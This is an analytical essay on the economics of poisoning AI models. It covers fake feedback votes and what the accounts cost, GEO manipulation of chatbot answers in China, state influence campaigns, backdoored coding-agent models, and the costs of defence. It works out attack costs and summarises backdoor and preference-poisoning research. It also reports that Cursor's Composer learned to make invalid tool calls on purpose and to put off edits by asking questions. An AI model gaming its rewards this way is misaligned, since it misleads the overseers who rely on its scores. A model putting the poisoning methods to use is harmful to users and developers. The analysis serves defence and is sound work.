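In March 2026, Cursor could produce a new version of its coding model every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if no result has become significantly worse. For Tab, rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took only 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, and its schedule may have changed. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*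 describes open-source software that other developers can use to train a coding assistant in a similar way, on accepted and rejected suggestions.

Short update cycles let an attacker make repeated attempts much faster. With an update every five hours, an attacker who needs 22 attempts for a good chance of success can make them in less than five days. At the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, about five a year, the same 22 attempts would take more than four years.

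Testing the result can still take many questions if the effect is small. Suppose a chatbot recommends the shoe seller's brand in 5 per cent of its answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 6 per cent, the seller would have to ask each version about 8,000 questions. Doing so in five hours would mean asking 27 a minute, which a usage limit might well prevent. If the rate had risen to 50 per cent, about 20 questions would be enough.

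Fast systems also tend to receive a lot of honest feedback. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Not every request leads to a suggestion, but 200 false acceptances would still be a tiny share of the data. Jackson and colleagues say that the rewards for Composer are noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Large batches probably make poisoning harder too, since in the experiments on near-constant poison counts, an attack needed more examples when many fell into the same batch. An attacker may have to spread the votes over many cycles, which uses up some of the time saved.

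Small flaws in Cursor's rewards have changed the behaviour of its Composer model without any attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Because these examples never counted against it, Composer learned to make such requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward, since the model would otherwise have edited less and less code. A poisoner who wanted one insecure habit in one type of program would hardly affect a measure as broad as how much code the model edits.

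Cursor is also exploring models tailored to particular organisations. Such a model would learn from far fewer people, so each false vote would have more influence, but the attacker would need accounts inside the organisation.

### An attack using only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone who can only write prompts and vote on the answers can change what a chatbot tells other people. The model writes the answers, so this attacker cannot put a false claim into the training data directly. But a model's answers are partly random, so the researchers used prompts that led it to give a false answer about as often as a true one, and rewarded the false one. Votes would have less effect if the model already gave the false answer every time, and the attacker could not vote for a false answer that never appeared.

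The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of feedback. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. The false claims were about invented creatures. When choosing between a true and a false statement, the model picked the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent afterwards. When the poisoned prompts also included the question the attacker wanted to influence, the rate rose to 65 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the developer would not have detected the attack from that test.

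A second experiment used false but plausible financial news. The model chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time without poison and 73 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suspect that clean feedback on other subjects does little to cancel the poison because it pushes the model's weights in unrelated directions. If so, only honest votes on the same question would offer much protection.

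Real users seldom give a chatbot two answers to choose from, and the results were much more mixed when the researchers asked open-ended questions. After training on 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model left out a basic security check in 60 per cent of the programs it wrote. But it did not repeat the invented facts or the false news, even after training on 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, invented facts appeared in 16 per cent of its answers.

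Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a claim that contradicts what it has learned. That would help the shoe seller, because chatbots already recommend real brands of running shoe. However, the team did not test product recommendations.

The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The model chose the false statement about 11 per cent of the time, far below the 51 per cent under KTO and not much above the original 5 per cent. It repeated the claim in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call these effects comparable to those under KTO.

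Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They calculated how many examples an attacker has to add to a preference dataset to make a model behave in a chosen way. Their results suggest that DPO keeps the model closer to its original behaviour than RLHF does when the attacker's target is far from it. The explanation is tentative, because they did not analyse KTO and they assumed an attacker who knows everything about the training process. In practice, an outsider seldom knows which method a provider uses, and the method could determine whether the attack works.

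### What the accounts cost

According to Bursztein, a major reason criminals buy accounts in bulk is that services limit how much each account can do. Most services require new users to enter a code sent by text message, and sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for their customers. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues studied this market using the Cambridge index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025).

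The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo identification. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggests in The Jerusalem Post that accounts on messaging apps may cost more to verify because the apps vet new users more strictly.

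The high price of verifications in Japan protects a service only if the service requires Japanese phone numbers. On Facebook, for example, an attacker can register an account in one country and use it to address people in another. A chatbot provider that treats votes from all countries alike would have the same weakness. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index lists OpenAI among the services for which sellers offer verifications.

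These prices are for verifications, some of which fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large supplier and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many services recognise and block them, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

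Suppose an attacker wants 200 accounts that each cast one vote, to match the 200 poisoned examples in *LLM Hypnosis*. The table shows what they would cost if the attacker also pays for failed attempts and the two Facebook success rates apply everywhere.

| Country of the phone numbers | Price per verification | Cost of 200 accounts if 90% work | Cost of 200 accounts if 21% work |
|---|---|---|---|
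| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $22 | $95 |
| United States | $0.26 | $58 | $248 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,096 | $4,695 |

A good supplier charging the average American price delivers a working account for 29 cents. A supplier with a 21 per cent success rate would have to charge about 6 cents per verification to match that.

The attacker also has to hold the conversations. If each vote takes two minutes of work at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, labour adds 24 cents per vote, and 200 votes from American accounts cost about $106 in total. But 200 new accounts that all ask about the same brand of shoe would look suspicious. If every account also held nine harmless conversations, labour would rise to $2.42 per vote and the total to about $540.

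### When the provider uses only some of the votes

If the provider trains on only a share p of the votes it receives, the attacker needs 200/p votes on average. The next table shows the cost of the accounts alone, still assuming one vote per account.

| Share of votes used | Votes needed | US numbers, 90% work | US numbers, 21% work | Japanese numbers, 90% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | $58 | $248 | $1,096 |
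| 10% | 2,000 | $578 | $2,476 | $10,956 |
| 1% | 20,000 | $5,778 | $24,762 | $109,556 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | $57,778 | $247,619 | $1.1 million |

The shoe seller in the earlier example could spend $8,000 on placements. With the better American supplier, the seller would break even if the provider used about 0.7 per cent of the votes, or 1.3 per cent counting the two minutes of labour. With Japanese phone numbers, the accounts alone would cost more than $8,000 if the provider used less than about 14 per cent of the votes.

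Leaving votes out raises the costs in the table only if the provider picks votes at random or discards suspicious ones, so that the attacker's votes are left out too. GitHub excludes business customers and people who have opted out, but an attacker can avoid both exclusions by opening individual accounts and leaving data sharing on. These exclusions therefore reduce the honest feedback but not the attacker's.

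The number of votes per account matters just as much. If each account can contribute ten votes and the provider uses every vote, the attacker needs only 20 accounts, which cost about $6. An influence cap, which limits how much any one contributor can change the model, therefore largely determines how many accounts the attacker has to buy. Charging for access would also raise the cost. If only votes from subscribers paying $20 a month counted, 200 accounts with one vote each would cost $4,000 for the first month.

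An attacker can vote again with any account the provider hasn't closed. If an update removes 30 per cent of the effect and the provider uses every vote, the seller needs about 60 new votes to restore it. These cost about $32 with new accounts but $15 with old ones, because the seller pays only for labour when reusing accounts.

All these estimates assume that 200 votes are enough. That may be realistic for a habit the model already has, such as writing a certain kind of insecure code. For an invented fact, 5,000 poisoned examples had only a weak effect, even though they made up half of the training data. Five thousand American accounts would cost about $1,400 from the better supplier. But if the attack works only when half the feedback is poisoned, the attacker has to match every honest vote. On a chatbot that collects ten million honest votes, the accounts alone would cost almost $3 million.

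### What attacks on shop recommendations cost

Researchers compared the costs and gains of false ratings long before chatbots had feedback buttons. In *Attacking Recommender Systems*, Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) studied how the number of inserted ratings affects an attack's success and compared the financial gain with the cost of the ratings. They concluded that an outside attacker can profit even when inserting ratings costs money. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005) had already found, in *Recommender Systems*, that attacks can succeed with very little knowledge of the system's data, so an attacker's fixed cost may be low.

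The 2007 result shows that feedback poisoning can be profitable, but shops and their recommenders have changed a lot since then. The cost of a rating depends heavily on the shop's rules. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) points out that most recommenders let people rate only what they have bought, which makes it expensive for a fake customer to rate many products.

Requiring a purchase before each rating can make fake ratings much more expensive. A verification for Amazon cost 12 cents on average, so 200 working accounts would cost about $27 from a supplier with a 90 per cent success rate. Suppose, with invented prices, that each account must also buy an $80 pair of shoes. A seller who promotes their own shoes gets most of that money back, and also the shoes if the buyer sends them on. If the shop keeps 15 per cent and postage costs $8, each rating costs $20 and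 200 ratings cost about $4,000. Using 200 ratings to lower a rival's score would mean spending $16,000 on the rival's shoes, unless the shop allows returns.

A recommender that matches similar customers raises the cost further, since each fake customer needs a history of other ratings. Ten other purchases at $15 each would add $150 per account, or $30,000 for 200 accounts. The seller could not recover that money from their own sales, and would have to use far fewer fake customers or find a shop that accepts ratings without a purchase. Free chatbots do not require a purchase, so votes on their answers can be much cheaper than ratings in a shop.

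## Who would pay for poisoning and what it earns

Fake votes and comments are worth buying only if the changed model is worth more to someone than their price. The shoe seller's income of $4,000 a month was an assumption. Prices from China, leaked planning documents and recent software attacks give a better idea of what real buyers might gain, although most of this evidence comes from methods that do not change a model's weights.

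### Brands and the invented wristband

In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how quickly a seller can get a chatbot to recommend a product. An industry insider made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*, he used GEO software to publish two articles about it, and two hours later a chatbot repeated their claims when he asked about the Apollo-9 by name. Over the next three days he published 11 more, including fake expert reviews and rankings. By then, according to the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, several chatbots were recommending the wristband unprompted. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported that one chatbot also recommended it to shoppers in the week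 of the broadcast.

The two-hour result was easy to achieve because nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so a search for the name could find only the planted articles. The later recommendations are more impressive because the Apollo-9 was competing with real wristbands. A running-shoe brand would face much more competition than the Apollo-9 did.

Chinese online shops sell such services openly. The China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone, gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed each a place among a chatbot's top three recommendations. If each client bought one three-month subscription at these prices, the provider took in about $104,000 to $953,000. The guarantee must fail for some clients if more than three want to be recommended for the same question.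 The provider's founder said that businesses all hope their rivals won't poison AI answers while doing so themselves, so some clients may be paying mainly to avoid falling behind.

Companies also pay to influence investors. Caixin Global reports that GEO vendors charge about 50,000 yuan ($7,200) a quarter to shape what chatbots tell people about a company's earnings. The vendors promise that 80 to 90 per cent of investors who ask will see the tailored version. Some clients want to bury bad news, and others want to plant damaging claims about competitors.

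All these services act mainly through retrieval, so their prices show what sellers will pay for a favourable answer, not what they would earn by changing a model's weights. The prices are still a useful check on the shoe seller's figures. The most expensive of the three-month subscriptions costs about $1,590 a month. If the seller valued a changed answer at that amount instead of $4,000, an attack on the weights with a 50 per cent chance of working for six months would bring in about $4,765 on average. Subtracting the fixed cost of $3,000 and the expected loss of $1,000 from detection leaves $765 for placements. The 4,000 placements in the original example cost $2,000, so the attack would lose money. Buyers may value an answer at more than they pay for it, but $4,000 a month seems high for an ordinary brand.

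### How Chinese regulators and platforms responded

*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported that China had no specific rules for GEO when CCTV broadcast its test. ByteDance said such tools did not affect its chatbot Doubao. Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model, but a model that reasons well can still give a bad answer if its search returns false pages.

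Regulators then turned to existing competition law. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports two fines of 50,000 yuan each. Regulators in Shenzhen fined a provider for inventing industry ratings and posting them on several social media sites so that chatbots would cite them. Regulators in Beijing fined another for making up figures about itself, including a 49 per cent market share. For a provider with 200 clients, such a fine comes to 250 yuan per client, about 7 per cent of the cheapest subscription. Even a provider that expected a fine every year could add it to the price.

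In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, the legal scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) explain that if a company invents a ranking, a regulator may not have to show that a chatbot cited it or that a customer believed it. It is much harder to act against a provider that floods the web with true but one-sided claims, or to prove that a provider interfered with the chatbot itself, because the same question can produce different answers. They also warn that removing the original article may not be enough, since other sites may have copied it. The effects of a GEO campaign can therefore continue after the subscription has ended and the fine has been paid.

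Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, describes the industry's own voluntary standards on pricing, contracts, manipulation and the measurement of results. On 17 October 2026, the AI company DeepSeek announced a search service that it said would filter out GEO manipulation. 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, cautions that the filter may not recognise every manipulation, but argues that this part of the GEO business has limited time left. Its profits depend on chatbots being bad at telling advertising from independent opinion, and chatbots are improving.

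### What fake reviews earn

The best evidence of actual sales comes from the older market for fake product reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. When sellers bought reviews, their products' average ratings and number of reviews rose significantly but briefly. Amazon temporarily tightened its policy, which let the economists separate the effect of the reviews from that of other promotion, and they found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products.

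Sellers who buy fake reviews typically refund the reviewer's purchase. Suppose an $80 pair of shoes costs $25 to make, the shop keeps $12 and postage is $8. Each refunded pair then costs the seller $45, while an ordinary sale earns $35. A fake review has to bring in about 1.3 extra sales to cover its cost before disappointed customers pull the rating down again.

A shop's recommender learns from review ratings, so fake reviews are arguably the one form of poisoning with a proven commercial return. Unlike someone poisoning a chatbot, the seller can see the product's rating and sales within days, and can stop buying reviews if they don't help.

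### Governments

A government doesn't need a financial return, and it can afford far more placements than a shoe brand. The best-known example is Russia's Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. If only one in 1,000 reached a training set, that would be 3,600 documents a year. But they would cover many subjects, so the number on any one claim might be small.

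Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, examined 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for spreading Kremlin disinformation. One plan, for Germany, mentions 200,000 web pages and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another proposes a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia that would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes and reach 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

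These are mostly activity targets, and they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers. In the leaked chats, a Kremlin official discusses funding and approvals. If the agency earns its money from government contracts, it can profit from a campaign that has no effect, as long as the people who approve its budget are satisfied. In the profit formula, the contract fee would replace q·r·T.

The risks have not stopped this work. The US sanctioned the agency's founder in 2024, yet the files run to April 2026. A hosting company suspended three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, and the country's prime minister won his election decisively after Russian operators had targeted him with false stories.

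Other governments use the same methods more openly. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing American opinion, some of it on material meant for chatbots. An American advertising firm working for Israel runs a website that presents itself as a think tank, where it published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) adds that every headline contains a question, the site has a file to help language models read it, and a detection tool classified three of the articles as entirely AI-written. The firm discloses its role on the site and in filings with the US Department of Justice, so it takes little legal risk.

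That is about 750,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that planted a backdoor in the largest model of the near-constant study. The comparison shows how cheap it has become to produce text in bulk, but these reports are political advocacy and contain no trigger. A developer could also exclude them all by blocking one website.

A large budget would go further in an attack on the weights. One per cent of $100 million would pay for 20 million comments at 5 cents each. If 4 per cent of them reached the training set, it would contain 800,000 planted comments. That is 77 times the lowest dose that shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only 40 per cent of what a government would need if the effect depends on the share of poison in a training set of ten trillion tokens. Whether the amount of poison needed grows with the training set is unsettled, and the answer matters even to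 a government.

### Did Russia "groom" the chatbots?

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in early 2025 that ten leading AI tools repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. In *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence*, Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka (2026) repeat the usual interpretation that the network deliberately feeds falsehoods to chatbots through search engines and web crawlers, a practice often called "LLM grooming".

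Other researchers think the chatbots repeat such claims mostly because of "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few or no reliable pages. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5 per cent of answers and cited Kremlin-linked sites in 8 per cent, usually with a warning.

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested two models on data voids only. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claims in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 per cent, though many of these answers included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers and Mistral in about a third. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the replies ranged from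 a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

The think tank Demos tested a broader set of five models on claims from one Russian propaganda organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, 52 per cent rebutted them, and 31 per cent used them without mentioning where they came from. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to well-known Russian state media outlets that are under EU sanctions.

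The percentages differ partly because the researchers chose different questions and counted different things as repetition. The high figures for data voids still fit the view that a lack of competing pages matters a great deal. GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. This cut the sites' appearances from 30 of 34 test answers to one, but Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before (10 and 13 of the 34 answers). Other pages may have carried the same claims, or the model may already have learned them, but the sample is too small to tell.

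The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can create a data void as well as find one. Only Russian state-aligned media reported the capture of Volnoye, for the same reason that nobody had reviewed the Apollo-9. Either way, new and obscure subjects are the cheapest to manipulate. These audits show that chatbots repeat planted claims, but they provide little evidence about the models' weights, since the chatbots could look the claims up.

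### Intruders and coding agents

Coding agents give intruders an attractive way into a company's computers, because programmers let the agents run commands on machines that hold passwords and unreleased software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such agents run hostile code. Any developer who downloads training examples or a model from someone else is at risk.

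An attacker who publishes an altered model doesn't need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a network, was enough to plant a backdoor in an agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that the method requires no retraining. However, frontier AI agents can detect the unusual weights.

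Ordinary fine-tuning is cheap too. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes work on a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small round of fine-tuning each. Persuading valuable victims to use a backdoored model is the difficult part.

The value of the victims can matter far more to an intruder's profit than the cost of the backdoor. Suppose an intruder spends $1,000 on the backdoor and $20,000 on making the model good enough to attract users. If each infected computer is worth 18 cents, the top price Herley reported for ordinary machines in bulk, the intruder needs about 117,000 of them to break even. If access to one company's cloud accounts is worth $10,000, three companies are enough.

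The model can stay useful to the intruder for a long time, because deleting it from a public website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Further training may weaken the backdoor, as it did in experiments by Zhan and colleagues. The intruder also risks prosecution, and a hosting site's records may help investigators find whoever uploaded the model.

Criminals already have faster ways to steal the same credentials without changing a model's weights. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft software package contained a program that stole access to cloud and GitHub accounts as soon as Python started. In June, a self-copying program called Miasma spread through project folders that programmers opened in AI coding tools and other editors. The incident took 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories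 offline within 105 seconds, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

### Protesters

The "poison AI" movement that TechRadar describes expects no income. If it succeeded, ordinary users would be the most likely to suffer first, and they may not notice that an answer has become less reliable.

Raising the price of a placement works poorly against protesters. A shoe seller who can spend $2 on each of 4,000 placements gives up when the price goes above $2, but protesters keep spending what they can spare and get fewer placements. If 1,000 volunteers each contribute $5 a month, they can make 5 million placements a month at a tenth of a cent each. A tenfold price increase reduces that to 500,000, and a second reduces it to 50,000.

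General damage also takes a lot of poison. To fill 0.1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set with 1,000-token pages, the volunteers would need 10 million pages in the final set. If Common Crawl captured everything they published and one page in 36 survived filtering, as in the small check of FineWeb, they would need about six years at 5 million placements a month. Protesters who learned to plant a backdoor would need far fewer pages, but a hidden trigger wouldn't make a chatbot frustrating for most people.

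### Why is profitable poisoning of weights so rare?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone making money by poisoning a commercial chatbot's weights. The OECD entry *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large models, but its summary names no affected model. Researchers have demonstrated poisoning many times, so the lack of confirmed criminal cases needs some explanation.

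Cheaper substitutes probably account for much of it. The next table compares the shoe seller's options, assuming that a successful attack earns $4,000 a month for six months. It also assumes that every method has a 50 per cent chance of success and an expected loss from detection of $1,000, that the effect on the weights doesn't fade, and that a GEO customer whose campaign fails cancels after the first three months.

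| Method | Spending if it fails | Spending if it works | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest GEO subscription | $520 | $1,040 | $10,220 |
| Most expensive GEO subscription | $4,765 | $9,530 | $3,850 |
| Poisoning weights, 4,000 placements at 50 cents | $5,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Poisoning weights, 263,000 comments at 5 cents | $16,000 | $16,000 | −$5,000 |

The more optimistic version of weight poisoning costs less than the expensive subscription, but a GEO customer can see results within days and doesn't have to find out how much poison a commercial model needs. The situation resembles Florêncio and Herley's example of the PIN check on payment cards, and it may not last. If DeepSeek's filters and similar ones succeed, GEO will become less profitable, and some of its customers may look for another way to influence answers, while others will buy advertisements.

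Slow and unobservable results are probably the other main reason. The delay is bearable, since a seller who borrows $5,000 at 20 per cent a year and waits nine months for the next model pays $750 in interest, an eighth of the expected profit. The lack of feedback is a much bigger problem, because uncertainty about the inclusion probability alone could add $8,000 to the seller's costs.

Poisoning is more common where systems learn quickly and let attackers see the result, which fits this explanation. The attacks on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal all targeted systems that kept adapting after their release, and there is a market for fake reviews. Such systems have been around longer than chatbots and are simpler to influence, so learning speed may not be the only cause. Still, the first profitable attack seems more likely to target a coding assistant that retrains every few hours on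 user feedback than the pretraining of a large chatbot.

Difficulty in collecting the money explains less. A brand that gets a chatbot to recommend its shoes earns its money through ordinary sales, and would do so even more easily once AI agents buy on users' behalf. Intruders can use the existing trade in stolen credentials. Collecting is a bigger problem for anyone selling poisoning as a service. A GEO provider can show a client its results by asking a chatbot a question, but a seller of poisoned weights can't. This may be why there is a market for GEO but, as far as anyone can see, none for poisoned weights.

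Profitable attacks may be happening without anyone noticing. OODA Loop's *Microsoft develops a new scanner to detect hidden backdoors in LLMs* describes backdoors in open models as a blind spot for the companies that use them, and a slight preference for one brand would be even harder to recognise as an attack. GEO articles may also enter training sets unintentionally, although the 13 articles about the Apollo-9 are far fewer than the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor.

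However, poor detection can hide only a limited number of attacks. Suppose each successful attack has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that none had come to light would be about 0.6 per cent after 100 successful attacks and 36 per cent after 20. If the chance of exposure were 1 per cent, all 100 would remain hidden more than a third of the time. The lack of confirmed cases therefore makes a large trade in poisoned weights unlikely, but a few dozen successful attacks could easily have gone unnoticed.

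## What defence costs and who bears it

Developers often can't tell whether anyone is poisoning their data, but they still have to decide how much to spend on defence. They pay to screen the data, lose honest documents to false alarms, investigate suspicious ones and repair any model the poison has reached. Roughly,

defence cost = k·N + x·f·N + a·R

- N is the number of documents, and k is the cost of screening each one.
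- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of honest documents that the filter flags.
- x is the cost of a false alarm. This is either the value of the lost document or the cost of checking it, whichever is lower.
- a is the chance that the developer has to repair the model, and R is the cost of doing so.

### Screening a web corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports how much computing it took to pick out the educational pages from FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The team had a large language model, Llama-3-70B, score 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores. Running the classifier over the whole corpus took 6,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

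Customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a similar market price of $2.82. At these prices, classifying FineWeb would cost about $16,000 to $21,000.

A language model could read every page instead. The table uses Google Cloud's prices for input to its Gemini models when the customer can wait for the results.

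| Method | Price per million tokens | Cost for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, H100s at $2.74 an hour | $0.0011 | $16,440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.125 | $1.9 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.15 | $2.25 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $1.50 | $22.5 million |

The model's instructions and answers would add somewhat to these figures. Even without them, the cheapest language model costs over 100 times as much as the classifier. A developer could run the classifier first and send only the most suspicious 1 per cent of the text to Gemini 4 Neon, which would cost about $241,000 in total.

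The FineWeb classifier identifies educational pages. A poison filter may be harder to build, because its developer would need examples of poison to train it on and can't know what the next attacker will write. The $16,440 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of running a small classifier, but it doesn't measure how much poison such a classifier would catch.

Developers who retrain frequently must pay to screen each new batch of data. If a coding assistant were trained on 5 billion new tokens every five hours, screening them with the small classifier would cost about $5 per update, or under $10,000 a year. Using the cheapest of the three language models would cost $625 per update, or $1.1 million a year.

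### Why most flagged documents are honest

FineWeb contains about 15 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Suppose 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of clean documents. It will flag about 248 poisoned documents and 15 million clean ones. Because poison is so rare, even a tiny error rate on clean documents produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

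| False-alarm rate | Honest documents flagged | Honest documents flagged per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 million | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 15 million | 60,000 |
| One in a million | 15,000 | 60 |
| One in 60 million | 250 | 1 |

Discarding everything the filter flags may be the cheapest option. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the developer loses a thousandth of the data, which would hardly affect the model if the errors were random. Having people spend a minute on each flagged document would take 250,000 hours and, at $20 an hour, cost $5 million. That is 33 cents per document, probably far more than an ordinary web page is worth to a developer. But an expert-written example for post-training might cost $50 to replace, so it makes sense to check those examples before deleting them.

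Discarding data can even improve a model. The FineWeb team filtered its dataset for educational text, which removed 91 per cent of the tokens. A model trained on the rest scored 37 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 33 per cent for one trained on the unfiltered data. The model trained on unfiltered data was better at predicting ordinary web text, however.

Filters can also remove the wrong documents. At one stage the FineWeb team deleted near-copies across all its web crawls together. In a crawl from 2013, the 10 per cent of the data that remained was worse than the 90 per cent removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team also rejected an older filter that deleted every line without final punctuation. That filter had improved one test score more than any other in its set, but it removed about 30 per cent of the tokens.

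Filtering errors that fall mostly on one subject are more harmful than random ones. A filter that flags enthusiasm for a product might delete many honest reviews of running shoes, leaving fewer to offset any planted reviews that got past it.

False alarms are a smaller problem where poison is more common. If 200 of 20,000 feedback votes are fake, a filter that catches 99 per cent of the fake votes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones will flag 198 of each.

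### Finding the poison after an attack

A developer who notices a model behaving strangely has to find out which training examples caused it. One method uses influence scores, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* takes an input that the poisoned model gets wrong and alters it in various ways. The influence of poisoned examples on the output then drops sharply, while the influence of clean examples does not consistently change. Retraining without the examples identified this way removed the effects of three attacks on image models.

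The investigation can begin only after someone has found an affected input, which may never happen if the effect is subtle.

The investigators may also have to find nearly all of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers had manipulated 1 per cent of the training data. Even when the developer had identified 80 per cent of the manipulated examples, retraining without them failed to remove the harm. This fits the finding that simple backdoors need a near-constant number of documents. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the developer removed 80 per cent, 400 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough in the 72-model experiment.

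### Why patching often fails

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. They poisoned 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of the data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters. No method matched retraining across the different kinds of attack.

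In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 69.6 per cent. A model retrained without them reached 89.2 per cent. The best unlearning method, which continued training on the clean images, reached 86.7 per cent. Another method retrained only the last layers of the network from scratch and reached 43.3 per cent. Three others reduced accuracy to chance.

Continued training on clean data repaired most of the visible damage, but it usually failed against poison that made the model misclassify a few chosen images. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily conclude that the repair had worked.

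The researchers also added faint random noise to some training examples as a tracer and kept a copy of it. The noise barely affects accuracy, but it leaves a trace in the weights that someone with the copy can measure. Most of the methods seemed to have removed the chosen examples when judged by a standard test, but the tracer showed that some of the examples' influence remained.

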